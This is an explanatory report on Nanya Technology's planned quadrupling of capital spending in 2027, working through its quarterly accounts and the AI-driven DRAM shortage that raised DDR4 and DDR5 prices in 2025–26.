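# Nanya's plan to quadruple capital spending in 2027 and the DRAM price surge behind it

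## Nanya, the memory it makes and what it announced in July 2026

Nanya Technology is a Taiwanese manufacturer of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the working memory of computers, phones and servers. On 10 July 2026 its president, Pei-Ing Lee, said at an online briefing that the company planned to spend more than NT$200 billion, about US$6.2 billion, on buildings and equipment in 2027. Reuters' *Taiwanese chipmaker Nanya plans $6b in spending in 2027, riding AI boom* put that at roughly four times the 2026 figure. Most of the money is meant for one new factory, Fab 5A, in the Taishan district of New Taipei City. Nanya could plan this because memory prices had risen steeply from a year earlier, when it was selling its chips for less than they cost to make.

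### DRAM and its relatives

A DRAM chip stores each bit, a single one or zero, as a small electric charge in a capacitor, with a transistor as the switch for reading and writing it. The charge leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the chip has to read and rewrite every bit many times a second (hence "dynamic"), and it loses its contents when the power goes off. DRAM is fast enough to supply a processor with data as it works, so a computer copies programs and files into it from slower storage before using them. The New Taipei City Government's profile of Nanya for investors lists smartphones, personal computers, servers, cloud data centres and self-driving vehicles among the products that contain DRAM.

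Standard DRAM comes in generations such as DDR3, DDR4 and DDR5. DDR stands for "double data rate", because the memory transfers data twice per clock cycle. Each generation is faster than the one before and runs at a lower voltage (1.5 volts for DDR3, 1.2 for DDR4, 1.1 for DDR5). Low-power versions such as LPDDR4 and LPDDR5, made for phones and other battery-powered devices, have their own standards.

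A circuit board designed for DDR4 will not take DDR5, and switching also requires a processor that supports the newer standard. A company that designed a network switch or an industrial computer around DDR4 will therefore keep buying it long after PC makers have moved to DDR5. If DDR4 becomes scarce, that company has to pay more or take the time to redesign its product. Much of Nanya's business is with buyers in this position.

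High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of several DRAM chips stacked together, joined by vertical wiring and placed right beside an AI processor. A stack has a thousand or more data lines, against 64 on an ordinary memory module, so it can move far more data at once. Most of the demand for DRAM, measured in bits, is still for conventional memory. Joseph Wu, a senior vice president of Nanya, expects HBM to make up nearly 10% of the bits customers want in 2026, according to TrendForce (2026), a Taiwanese market-research firm.

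Unlike DRAM, NAND flash keeps data for years without power because its cells trap charge behind an insulating layer, but it is much slower to read and write. A solid-state drive (SSD) consists mainly of NAND chips, but many SSDs also contain some DRAM, which the drive uses as a fast buffer and to store the index of where each piece of data sits. So companies that make SSDs also buy DRAM.

### How a memory maker counts

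Gross margin is revenue minus the cost of the goods sold, as a percentage of revenue. TechNews reported in *南亞科 Q2 毛利率衝上 79.5%「超過台積電」！總座李培瑛正向看韓廠大擴產* (2026) that Nanya made a gross profit of NT$65.6 billion on revenue of NT$82.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a margin of 79.5%. Memory that sold for NT$100 had therefore cost about NT$20 to produce. In the second quarter of 2025, according to CFOtech Asia, Nanya made a gross loss of NT$2.17 billion on revenue of NT$10.53 billion, a margin of minus 20.6%, or nearly NT$121 of cost for every NT$100 of sales.

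Revenue is the volume of memory sold, called bit shipments, multiplied by the average selling price per bit across all products. The industry measures volume in bits because chips differ in capacity, so one 16-gigabit chip counts as much as two 8-gigabit chips. In the first quarter of 2026, Nanya's average selling price rose by more than 70% from the previous quarter and its bit shipments fell by a mid-single-digit percentage, according to Nanya Technology's *Q1 2026 Investor Conference* (2026). A 70% rise in price and a 5% fall in shipments would multiply revenue by 1.70 × 0.95, or 1.615, which is 61.5% growth. Reported growth was 63.1%, and a slightly favourable exchange rate accounts for the difference.

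A company's average selling price can also rise because it sells more of its expensive products, even if no individual price changes. Suppose it sells 90 units of DDR4 at $10 and 10 units of DDR5 at $20, for an average of $11. If it sells 50 of each the next quarter at the same prices, the average rises to $15. A jump in the average selling price is therefore evidence that memory has become more expensive only to the extent that the product mix has stayed about the same.

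Manufacturers sell most DRAM at contract prices, which they negotiate with regular buyers for a period, often a quarter. The spot price is what buyers pay for immediate delivery. If a manufacturer agrees in March to supply memory from April to June at $10, and the spot price climbs to $15 by June, a manufacturer with 80% of its sales under contract averages only $11 in June. Contract prices also lag when spot prices fall. Nanya was caught by a rise in 2025. That July, Lee said customers had settled most second-quarter contracts during the first quarter, when the market was gloomy, according to a report by the journalist 魏 for the Taiwanese financial site cnyes. Prices of memory for non-AI uses also dropped sharply in April and May. Nanya's average selling price for the quarter fell, even though DDR4 was recovering by June.

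Capital spending (capex) is money spent on buildings and equipment. A company pays the cash in the year of purchase, but its accounts spread the cost over the asset's working life as depreciation. A machine that costs NT$10 billion and lasts five years adds NT$2 billion to costs in each of those years. Capital spending and depreciation can therefore differ widely in any one period. According to Nanya Technology's *Consolidated Financial Statements With Independent Auditors' Review Report* (2026), the company paid NT$6.49 billion for property, plant and equipment in the first quarter of 2025 and booked NT$3.89 billion of depreciation. A year later the amounts were NT$2.81 billion and NT$2.86 billion. Nanya's high margins in 2026 thus reflect depreciation on machines it bought in earlier years, but not yet on those it plans to buy in 2027.

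### A small company in fourth place

Nanya was founded on 4 March 1995 and has traded on the Taiwan Stock Exchange since August 2000. It belongs to the Formosa Plastics group, one of Taiwan's large industrial conglomerates. The Next Web's *Nanya plans a $6bn spending surge in 2027* (2026) describes its traditional business as commodity DRAM for PCs and consumer devices, the part of the market with the lowest margins. The group has publicly backed the new factory from the start. Wang's *Nanya to invest NT$300bn for new 12-inch fab* includes a photograph of the group's chairman, William Wong, beside Nanya's chairman at the announcement of an earlier version of the project, then priced at about NT$300 billion.

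Nanya was the world's fourth-largest DRAM supplier in the first quarter of 2026, with 1.6% of the market, according to TrendForce's *Nanya Tech Unveils Up to US$10.7B Fab 5A Investment Plan Through 2029* (2026). Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate the industry. Nanya's revenue of US$1.55 billion, at a 1.6% share, implies a world market of about US$97 billion that quarter. A company of that size has to accept the market price. Even if the new factory doubled Nanya's output, world supply would rise only slightly, and Nanya's selling price will depend far more on what the three large manufacturers build.

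Its range runs from DDR3 to DDR5, with the low-power versions alongside, but older memory makes up the bulk of it. Lee said in January that DDR4 and low-power DDR4 accounted for roughly 70% of shipments, as Tom's Hardware's *Nanya to quadruple capital spending to $6.2 billion in 2027* recalled in July. DDR5 brings in about 10% of revenue. (One figure is a share of volume and the other a share of sales, so the two do not add up to 80% of anything.)

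Nanya has been developing customised high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with three partner companies for release at the end of 2026. It is intended for edge AI, meaning AI that runs on devices outside the data centre. Tom's Hardware reports that Lee has ruled out making any of the standard kinds, from HBM2 to HBM4, so Nanya does not compete with SK Hynix to supply memory for Nvidia's processors. The Next Web describes the company as moving into AI servers with customised HBM, which could wrongly suggest that it does.

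Nanya's sales to data centres are mostly ordinary DRAM for servers, their SSDs and network cards. AI infrastructure and server products made up more than 20% of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Rally Lifts Nanya Tech’s 2Q Gross Margin to Nearly 80%* (2026). The AI boom affects the rest of Nanya's sales chiefly by raising prices, as the largest manufacturers shift capacity away from older memory.

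### What Lee said on 10 July

The 2027 figure was preliminary, and Nanya's board had not approved it. Lee said so at the briefing, but many headlines left out both facts.

Reports also differ on the number. Reuters gives NT$200 billion as a minimum ("more than"). Three days later, Han (2026) gave it as a maximum ("as much as") in *Nanya lifts long-term capacity to 50%, eyes 4x capex in 2027*, an article for the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES.

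The Chinese-language reports largely clear this up. On the day of the briefing, *看好記憶體續缺貨！南亞科明年砸逾2000億 拚擴產迎AI商機* (吳, 2026), published by the news site NOWnews, reported that spending in 2027 would 上看2,000多億元. The verb 上看, literally "look up to", is common in Taiwanese financial news for a figure that may climb as high as a certain level, and 2,000多億 means "200-odd billion". The NOWnews headline uses 逾, which means "more than". DIGITIMES also used 上看 in its Chinese report, *南亞科LTA產能佔5成、擁美系AI大客戶 2027資本支出倍數跳增* (2026), and the English "as much as" is probably a literal translation of it.

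"More than" is therefore the better wording for the amount. But the Chinese verb expresses a hope or an expectation, so Reuters' "plans" sounds firmer than the original. A fair translation is that spending could reach somewhat over NT$200 billion.

### Four times what?

The multiple depends on the 2026 spending figure, which changed during the year. In January 2026 Nanya planned to spend NT$50 billion that year, Han and Strom reported in *Nanya Technology posts 4Q25 profit over NT$10 billion*. On 4 March the board approved a budget of up to NT$52 billion, which was still in force when Lee said at the briefing that the year's spending would be more than NT$50 billion. NT$200 billion is four times the January plan and about 3.8 times the March budget. Four times the March budget would be NT$208 billion, which is consistent with "two hundred-odd billion".

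Nanya's capital budget for 2026 was already rising. In May the chairman, Tzou Ming-jen, said that Nanya would spend more than NT$52 billion in 2026 to speed up the new factory, according to DIGITIMES's *AI memory crunch pushes Nanya Technology toward 2027 fab ramp*. DIGITIMES's *南亞科加速5A新廠建置 資本支出上調34%至697億元* (2026) reported that the board raised the limit by 34% on 5 August, to NT$69.7 billion. NT$200 billion is about 2.9 times that new limit.

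| Base for the comparison | NT$ billion | NT$200 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Actual spending in 2025 | 13.4 | 14.9 |
| Plan for 2026, January | 50 | 4.0 |
| Budget for 2026, approved 4 March | up to 52 | 3.8 |
| Budget for 2026, approved 5 August | up to 69.7 | 2.9 |

"Quadruple" was a reasonable description on 10 July but was out of date within four weeks. It also compares an unapproved plan with a spending limit, of which Nanya had used only NT$2.8 billion by the end of March. Nanya's actual capital spending, in the first row of the table, is a better basis for comparison. The company spent NT$13.2 billion in 2023, NT$16.1 billion in 2024 and NT$13.4 billion in 2025, according to figures that Tom's Hardware collected. The planned NT$200 billion is about fifteen times the 2025 figure.

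Nanya's profits from 2013 to 2025 totaled about NT$206 billion, after subtracting its losses in 2023 and 2024. The spending planned for 2027 would take nearly all of that. But Nanya earned NT$50.19 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, and four such quarters would cover the 2027 plan. Prices kept rising after the briefing, and the gross margin reached 85.7% in the third quarter, according to 三立新聞網's *快訊／南亞科法說 Ｑ3營收驚人數字曝*.

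None of this income comes from the new factory. Fab 5A should start processing wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, in the second half of 2027 and reach 30,000 a month in 2028. By October Lee was aiming for 50,000 a month in 2030 and putting the total cost at close to NT$480 billion, as 三立新聞網's *南亞科擴大資本支出 未來月產能5萬片* reported. The factory will have to earn that money back at prices from 2028 onward, which nobody yet knows.

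## What Nanya's accounts show about price, volume and profit

Nanya's quarterly revenue rose almost thirteenfold between the second quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, while the cost of the memory it sold rose by about half. Higher prices account for most of the difference. This matters for the new factory because a fall in prices would remove the extra income, and Nanya has little extra volume to offset the loss.

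### Six quarters of results

| Quarter | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Cost of goods sold (NT$ billion) | Gross margin | Net income (NT$ billion) | Average selling price, change on previous quarter | Bit shipments, change on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 10.5 | 12.7 | −20.6% | −4.1 | down mid-single digit | up nearly 70% |
| Q3 2025 | 18.8 | 15.3 | 18.5% | 1.6 | up about 40% | up more than 20% |
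| Q4 2025 | 30.1 | 15.3 | 49.0% | 11.1 | up more than 30% | up 10–15% |
| Q1 2026 | 49.1 | 15.8 | 67.9% | 26.1 | up more than 70% | down mid-single digit |
| Q2 2026 | 82.5 | 16.9 | 79.5% | 50.2 | up more than 60% | flat |
| Q3 2026 | 133.6 | 19.2 | 85.7% | 87.6 | up more than 60% | down mid-single digit |

The first row draws on *Nanya Technology (2408) Q2 2025 earnings summary* from Quartr, a service that condenses company results. The second draws on the Taipei Times, which noted that in the third quarter of 2025 Nanya made its first profit in about three years. Han and Strom reported the price and shipment changes for the fourth quarter. The 2026 rows use, in order, Nanya Technology's own slides, Quartr's *Nanya Technology (2408) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026), and the third-quarter results reported by 三立新聞網. "Mid-single digit" is the company's phrase and means roughly 4% to 6%. For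 most quarters, the cost column is revenue minus gross profit.

Nanya announces its results within about two weeks of the end of a quarter, before its auditor has checked them. In its release for the first quarter of 2026, Nanya Technology (2026) described all the numbers as unaudited. It published its second- and third-quarter results on 10 July and 12 October, and the monthly sales figures are also the company's own. KPMG reviewed the first-quarter accounts in May and left revenue, gross profit and net income unchanged. In Nanya Technology's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026), KPMG warns that a review, which consists mainly of questions to management and analytical checks, is much narrower than an audit. The only visible revision in these six quarters was to net income for the fourth quarter of 2025, which was NT$11.08 billion in January and NT$11.09 billion in later slides.

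Most of Nanya's gross profit became net income. For every NT$100 of sales in the second quarter of 2026, the memory cost about NT$20.5 to make, and research, selling and administration cost NT$5.8. Interest and other income added NT$1.8 and tax subtracted NT$14.7, leaving NT$60.8 of net income. These amounts are calculated from the results in *Nanya sales surge as DRAM prices drive margin gains* (Mitchell, 2026). Net income rose 93% from the previous quarter, but earnings per share rose only 74% because Nanya had issued new shares in April.

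Customers were also paying their bills. Nanya's operations brought in NT$31.5 billion of cash in the first quarter of 2026, more than its net income, and less than 1% of what customers owed at the end of March was overdue.

### Why costs did not follow prices up

Nanya's quarterly revenue rose from NT$30.1 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 to NT$133.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or to 4.4 times its earlier level. Cost of goods sold rose by only about 25%, from NT$15.3 billion to NT$19.2 billion. Costs therefore fell from 51% of revenue to 14.3%, and the gross margin rose from 49% to 85.7%. Additional gross profit made up NT$99.7 billion, or 96%, of the NT$103.6 billion increase in quarterly revenue.

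A memory maker's costs depend on how much it makes and sells, and hardly at all on the price. Processing a wafer takes the same chemicals, electricity and machine time whether the chips on it sell for $2 or $12. Nanya's results fit this closely. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, its shipments more than doubled and its cost of goods sold rose 91%. In the next quarter, shipments stayed flat, the average price rose by more than 60%, and costs rose 7%.

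Nanya's cost per bit rose by nearly 40% during the boom, between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Shipments fell by around 5% in the first quarter of 2026, held steady in the second and fell by around 5% again in the third, so Nanya sold about 10% fewer bits in the third quarter than at the end of 2025. Its costs rose by 25% over the same period.

Bonuses explain part of that. Nanya's articles of incorporation reserve 1% to 12% of pre-tax profit for employees. The company set aside NT$1.5 billion for this in the first quarter of 2026 and nothing a year earlier, when it was losing money. Salaries charged to the cost of goods sold rose from NT$0.62 billion to NT$1.71 billion over the same year. Such costs would fall again if profits fell.

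Two accounting effects raised the margin only slightly. The first is the reversal of inventory write-downs. A company has to write down its stock when the market price of memory drops below what it cost to make, and it can reverse the write-down when prices recover, which raises profit without any extra sales. Nanya's reversal in the first quarter of 2026 was NT$9.5 million, against a total cost of sales of NT$15.8 billion. The second is depreciation, which fell by about NT$1 billion from a year earlier and accounted for roughly two percentage points of the 67.9% margin.

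### A third more memory at about six times the price

Nanya's second-quarter revenue was 684% higher in 2026 than in 2025, or 7.84 times as high. Nanya did not publish how much of the rise came from price and how much from volume, but multiplying together the quarterly changes in each gives a fair estimate.

The shipment ranges are narrower than the price ranges, so it is best to start there. For the third quarter of 2025 the company gave growth of more than 20%. The analyst Sravan Kundojjala put it in the mid-20s, in notes that AI Gossip (2025), in *Nanya 3Q25*, reposted. Taking 25% for that quarter, 12.5% for the next, a 5% fall in the first quarter of 2026 and no change in the second gives:

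1.25 × 1.125 × 0.95 × 1.00 = 1.34

Nanya therefore sold about a third more memory than a year earlier. Dividing the revenue multiple of 7.84 by the volume multiple of 1.34 gives prices about 5.9 times their year-earlier level. The lowest plausible shipment figures give a price multiple of about 6.3, and the highest give about 5.6.

Multiplying the company's price figures instead (1.40 × 1.30 × 1.70 × 1.60) gives only 4.95, because three of the four are minimums, stated as "more than" a round number, and the shortfalls compound. An extra 4% or so in each quarter closes the gap.

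Revenue rose by NT$72 billion. Selling a third more memory at the old price would have added about NT$3.5 billion, while selling the old volume at the new price would have added about NT$51 billion. The remaining NT$17 billion or so came from the price increase on the additional memory.

Exchange rates make the estimate slightly less precise. Buyers generally pay for DRAM in US dollars, so a stronger Taiwan dollar reduces Nanya's reported revenue. In the third quarter of 2025, revenue rose 78% in Taiwan dollars and, by Kundojjala's calculation, 83% in US dollars. In the first quarter of 2026, a weaker Taiwan dollar added a low-single-digit percentage to reported revenue. Over the whole year, exchange rates might move the price multiple by a few percent, too little to change the conclusion.

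Nanya's slides for the first quarter of 2026 also give changes from a year earlier, which provide a check on the method. Shipments rose by more than 100% and prices by more than 200%. Chaining the quarterly figures over the same period agrees with this, giving about 2.3 times the bits and a little over three times the price after removing the currency effect.

The result also depends heavily on the starting quarter. Shipments jumped by nearly 70% in the second quarter of 2025 while prices fell, so volume plays a far larger part in a comparison that starts from the first quarter. The usual comparison starts from the second quarter, after most of the growth in volume had happened.

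Some of that growth came from selling existing stock. Nanya's inventories fell from NT$37.6 billion at the end of March 2025 to NT$24.3 billion a year later, including a drop in finished goods from NT$21.5 billion to NT$9.8 billion. The total reduction equals more than a fifth of the company's cost of goods sold over those twelve months. Nanya can't repeat a sale of old stock on that scale, which helps explain why shipments stopped growing in 2026 just as prices were rising fastest. The company expects shipments to stay roughly flat until the new factory starts producing, according to 黃 (2026), in *南亞科9月營收又創高！年增逾5倍 Q3衝上1,336億「一季抵半年」*.

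In July Nanya forecast that shipments for all of 2026 would grow by a high-teens percentage. Shipments were so weak in early 2025 that the annual total can rise even though Nanya sold fewer bits in the third quarter of 2026 than in the last quarter of 2025.

A change in the product mix could also have raised the average price. The accounts don't show the mix, because they report NT$49.07 billion of the first quarter's NT$49.09 billion in sales simply as DRAM. DDR4 and low-power DDR4 made up more than half of shipments in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Taipei Times, and roughly 70% by January. Even if these chips sold for twice as much per bit as everything else, a shift from 50% to 70% would raise the average price by about 13%. One large buyer doesn't explain the increase either, because sales grew in every region Nanya lists between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, from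 about threefold in Japan to ninefold in Taiwan.

Reports on the July results sometimes use figures from the wrong quarter. Tom's Hardware explained the 684% year-on-year rise with a price increase of more than 70% and a small fall in shipments, which it correctly labelled as first-quarter figures. In the second quarter of 2026, prices rose by more than 60% and shipments were flat. Neither quarter's changes can explain the rise over the whole year, during which shipments grew by about a third, but Tom's Hardware was right that higher prices caused most of it.

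### How far prices could fall

With a margin of 79.5%, Nanya could absorb a large fall in prices. The table below keeps costs and shipments at their levels in the second quarter of 2026 and changes only the price.

| Fall in average selling price | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Gross profit (NT$ billion) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 65.6 | 79.5% |
| 25% | 61.9 | 45.0 | 73% |
| 50% | 41.3 | 24.3 | 59% |
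| 75% | 20.6 | 3.7 | 18% |
| 79.5% | 16.9 | 0 | 0% |
| 83% | 14.0 | −2.9 | −21% |

If prices fall by a fraction *f*, the margin becomes 1 − 0.205 ÷ (1 − *f*), where 0.205 is cost as a share of revenue before the fall. If prices halve, costs rise from 20.5% to 41% of revenue and the margin drops to 59%, which would still be high for most manufacturers.

Gross margin understates the changes in gross profit, though. When prices halve, the margin falls by about a quarter, but gross profit falls by 63%. The same is true of increases. In the third quarter of 2026 the margin rose by only 6.2 percentage points, while gross profit rose 74%, from NT$65.6 billion to NT$114.5 billion. Nanya has to recover the cost of a factory from its profit in Taiwan dollars, so the third column of the table matters most.

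An 83% fall would return the price to its level in the second quarter of 2025, and the margin in that row is almost exactly the one Nanya reported then. The margins match because the cost per bit was about the same in both quarters. Nanya's swing from a 20.6% gross loss to a 79.5% gross margin therefore came, in effect, from the change in price alone.

Prices kept climbing, and by the third quarter of 2026 Nanya's average price was about ten times that of the second quarter of 2025, by the same chain of estimates. Costs had dropped to 14.3% of revenue. If the price then halved, the gross margin would be 71%, and a fall of 85.7% would wipe out the gross profit. But a return to the spring 2025 price would be a fall of about 90%, and with the higher third-quarter costs, Nanya's loss would be considerably deeper than the one it made then.

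These calculations assume a mild downturn, in which customers keep buying as much as before. In a real one, customers often cut orders to use up their own stocks, so the manufacturer sells fewer bits, spreads its fixed costs over less output and may have to write down what it can't sell. Lower bonuses would offset a little of the damage to profit, but depreciation on the new factory would add to it.

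### Slower growth since July

The monthly sales figures are more recent than the quarterly accounts, though they include no costs and do not separate price from volume.

| Month in 2026 | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Change on previous month |
|---|---|---|
| May | 27.7 | +8.6% |
| June | 29.4 | +6.2% |
| July | 43.9 | +49.3% |
| August | 44.7 | +1.9% |
| September | 45.1 | +0.9% |
| October | 46.5 | +3.1% |
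| November | 47.3 | +1.8% |

The May and June figures are from TechNews' *年月雙成長！南亞科 6 月營收 293.88 億元，上半年累計營收年增 643%* (2026), and those for August and September are from 黃. Nearly all of the third quarter's growth came in July. In *Nanya Technology July revenue hits record as DDR4 contract prices surge*, Han (2026) attributed this growth to higher DDR4 contract prices, and the expiry of older, cheaper contracts also contributed. Monthly revenue barely changed in August and September. Even so, Nanya's third-quarter revenue exceeded its revenue for the whole first half of the year, as 黃 pointed out.

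Revenue did not jump again at the start of the fourth quarter, with October's only 3.1% above September's. It was still the twelfth consecutive monthly record, and prices rose while shipments declined, according to the headline of Han (2026), *Nanya Technology's October revenue hits record high for 12th consecutive month*. November's revenue of NT$47.3 billion was the thirteenth record in a row, according to 东方财富网's *南亚科11月营收同比增长365% 连续13个月创高* (2026).

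If December revenue matches November's, fourth-quarter revenue will be about NT$141 billion, 5.6% more than in the third quarter. Revenue grew by at least 60% in each of the previous five quarters. Falling shipments can't explain so large a slowdown. Even if Nanya sold 10% fewer bits than in the third quarter, its average price would have risen by only about 17%, compared with more than 60% in each of the previous two quarters.

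This is compatible with Focus Taiwan's *Nanya Technology expects DRAM prices, margins to rise in Q4* (2026), which reported that Lee told investors on 12 October he expected prices and gross margins to keep rising in the fourth quarter. Both can rise while profit barely grows, and institutional investors seem to expect roughly that. 三立新聞網's *南亞科11月驚人營收後 再曝1訊息* (2026) reported their estimate that earnings per share could reach NT$74.51 for the year. Nanya had earned NT$49.28 per share by the end of September, which leaves NT$25.23 for the fourth quarter, slightly less than the third quarter's NT$25.40.

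It is hard to tell from sales figures alone why growth slowed. The market may be calming down, or Nanya may have committed more of its output to contracts whose prices no longer rise with the market. These explanations have quite different implications for 2028, when the new factory should be running.

The accounts also cannot show how long high prices will last, and Nanya's management has struggled to forecast even one quarter ahead. In July 2025 the company expected a gross profit in the third quarter and thought a net profit possible in the fourth, but it made a net profit in the third. In January 2026 it expected its average selling price to rise by at least 10% in the first quarter, and possibly by more than 20%, according to Quartr's *Nanya Technology (2408) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. The price rose by more than 70%. Both forecasts were too low, but Nanya made them while prices were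 recovering, so they don't indicate how early it would predict a fall.

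## What market prices show about the DRAM shortage

Nanya's average selling price rose about tenfold in five quarters, and most of that rise was common to the whole industry. The research firm Counterpoint estimated that worldwide DRAM revenue grew 369% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, to nearly US$200 billion, while shipments grew about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. These figures imply that the average DRAM price was about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier (4.69 ÷ 1.04). Nanya's average price rose roughly sevenfold over the same period, so the older memory it makes went up faster than DRAM in general.

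### How price services measure a private market

Memory makers and their customers keep their contracts private, so public prices come from firms that collect figures from the trade. The best-known service, TrendForce's DRAMeXchange, publishes average contract prices for standard chips. Press reports usually quote its price for an 8-gigabit (one-gigabyte) DDR4 chip for PCs. That series started in June 2016 at $2.90, according to 东方财富网's *10月DRAM价格再创新高！机构：四季度涨价态势延续* (2026). DRAMeXchange also averages spot prices, which come from small trades among distributors and change daily.

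The average contract price is less precise than its decimal places suggest. 东方财富网 reported that in the talks for the fourth quarter of 2026, some makers asked for price increases of 15% to 20%, customers resisted, and large deals stalled. The average for a month like that is presumably based on fewer and smaller deals than usual.

Large customers also seem to pay much less than the benchmark. The brokerage GF Securities uses $16 a gigabyte as its reference contract price for conventional DRAM in 2027, according to 金融界's *广发证券（香港）下调2027年DRAM合约价格涨幅预期* (2026). The DDR4 benchmark was already $27.50 in October 2026, and GF does not expect prices to fall during 2027. The benchmark is therefore a better guide to how fast prices are changing than to what a typical gigabyte costs.

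### From a three-year slump to record prices

In autumn 2025, Lee said the recovery followed a three-year downward spiral in DRAM for PCs, phones and consumer electronics, the Taipei Times reported. DDR4 led the recovery. By the first quarter of 2026, DDR3 contract prices were also rising sharply, according to TrendForce. By the end of June, the shortage had spread from HBM and other premium products to almost every kind of memory, according to *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (Han 2026, DIGITIMES).

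The latest prices of the two main PC chips are these:

| Chip | Contract, September 2026 | Contract, October 2026 | Spot, 27 November 2026 | Spot above October contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR4, 8 gigabits | $26.00 | $27.50 | $42.71 | 55% |
| DDR5, 16 gigabits | about $50 | about $52 | $60.33 | 16% |

The DDR5 contract prices are from 东方财富网's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026), which gives the capacity as 16 gigabytes, though the price fits a 16-gigabit chip. The spot prices are from 권's *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (2026).

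In October, the price of DDR4 was about 9.5 times its level when the series began ten years earlier. It rose in November for the eighth month in a row, but weak demand for PCs slowed the increase, according to 이데일리's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026). The price of DDR5 set a record for the tenth month in a row in October, at more than twice its level at the end of 2025.

Quarterly changes show the slowdown more clearly. In the table below, the rises for the second and third quarters come from press reports that TrendForce relayed in October, according to 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). The forecasts in the table are from TrendForce itself.

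| Quarter | Change in DRAM contract prices | Change in industry revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2026 | about +80% | about +60% |
| Q3 2026 | about +40% | +24.5% |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | +10–15%, or +15–20% including HBM | – |
| Q1 2027 (forecast) | +5–10% | – |

The fourth-quarter forecast looks about right so far, since buyers and sellers have agreed on prices more than 10% above the third quarter's. GF Securities has cut its forecast of price growth in the first quarter of 2027 from 10% to 6%, which is within TrendForce's range. Prices rose several times faster in the spring and summer of 2026 than in the fourth quarter. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) describes the fourth quarter as having the sharpest increases, which is true only in comparison with 2027.

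TrendForce gives two reasons for the slowdown, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Long-term agreements cap prices for nearly half of the volume customers buy, and PC and phone makers are close to the limit of what they can absorb. Both possible explanations for Nanya's flat autumn sales, a calmer market and contracts that hold prices down, therefore apply to the whole industry.

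### TrendForce's July forecast

In July 2026, TrendForce forecast that contract prices of conventional DRAM would rise 13% to 18% in the third quarter. If the reported 40% is right, the actual rise was more than twice the top of that range.

However, the 40% figure may include HBM, and it is hard to reconcile with revenue. TrendForce put third-quarter DRAM revenue at US$192.6 billion, 24.5% more than in the second quarter. If every price had risen by 40%, shipments would have had to fall by 11% to produce that total. There is a similar gap between price increases and revenue growth in the second quarter.

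A likely explanation is that the big increases applied only to memory without a price ceiling. If half of all memory rose by 40% and the other half by 9%, the average rise would be 24.5%, which would match the growth in revenue if shipments were unchanged. On this reading, the forecast was still too low, but by less than it appears from the headline figure. It would have been right only if shipments had grown by at least about 5%.

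The forecast for older memory was clearly too low. Nanya's average price rose by more than 60%. According to *南亞科：Q4毛利率還會再成長 策略夥伴洽談入股搶產能* (林, 2026), part of that rise was Nanya catching up with other sellers' earlier increases, because some of its older contracts had run until June.

The extra demand in the third quarter came mainly from North American cloud companies. After signing multi-year agreements, they ordered more RDIMMs, the memory modules used in servers. TrendForce considers these additional orders the main reason contract prices rose. Unlike the agreements, such orders can stop at short notice.

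### How AI demand made old memory scarce

Nanya makes almost no memory that goes beside AI processors, yet its prices rose faster than those of the companies that make it. AI demand affects Nanya's prices through the factories of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which together earned 87% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

An AI data centre needs HBM for its AI processors and large amounts of ordinary DRAM for the servers around them. According to 林, Lee said in October 2026 that AI demand had spread from HBM and low-power DDR5 to networking, storage and system management, which reduced the supply left for traditional uses. The three large makers responded by moving production to HBM and DDR5, which earned them more.

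HBM takes up a larger share of factory capacity than of output because a wafer of HBM yields fewer usable bits than a wafer of ordinary DRAM. The vertical wiring makes each chip larger than an ordinary DRAM chip of the same capacity, and one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. Lee put HBM at about 9% of memory shipments in October 2025. If an HBM wafer yields a third as many bits as an ordinary one, that 9% would occupy about 23% of the industry's wafers. Using those wafers for ordinary DRAM instead would increase the industry's total bit output by about 18%.

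The large makers took much of the capacity from their oldest products. DDR4 production shrank first, and Nanya attributed the 2025 price jump to the resulting shortage of DDR4 and low-power DDR4. Nanya also said that converting the lines back would take time, effort and money, according to the Taipei Times. TrendForce expects the Korean makers to reduce PC memory production as well, by at least 20% in 2027 compared with 2026, 东方财富网 reported.

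The remaining DDR4 goes to whoever will pay most, and many of the buyers have no alternative. If a $2,000 network switch contains $10 worth of DDR4, a tenfold price rise adds $90 to its cost, or 4.5% of the selling price. The manufacturer will usually pay that before it redesigns the board, tests it again and asks customers to approve the new version. A laptop maker has more room to adjust because it can sell a model with less memory. Prices of old memory therefore have to rise a long way before enough buyers drop out for demand to match supply.

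High DDR4 prices also do little to bring supply back. A large maker that can sell server memory under a multi-year agreement gains little by returning to a product it is abandoning, and the smaller makers have few spare machines. As a result, DDR4 costs more per bit than DDR5, its faster successor. October contract prices per gigabit were $3.44 for DDR4 and $3.25 for DDR5. Spot prices in late November were $5.34 and $3.77.

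TrendForce's revenue ranking for the third quarter of 2026, as Evertiq reported it, shows the same pattern by company:

| Supplier | DRAM revenue (US$ billion) | Change on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 72.8 | +19.4% |
| SK Hynix | 55.3 | +43.4% |
| Micron | 39.8 | +10.4% |
| Nanya | 4.18 | +59.9% |
| Winbond | 1.49 | +48.9% |
| PSMC (own products) | 0.20 | +74.2% |

All three smaller Taiwanese suppliers grew faster than any large supplier. Nanya's share of world DRAM revenue rose from 1.6% in the first quarter to 2.2% in the third, although it shipped slightly fewer bits.

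The DRAM shortage has been general, with DDR4 the extreme case. The newest memory also became much more expensive, as SK Hynix's 43% growth shows. TrendForce attributes that growth to steep price increases on products for cloud customers.

### Winbond and Macronix

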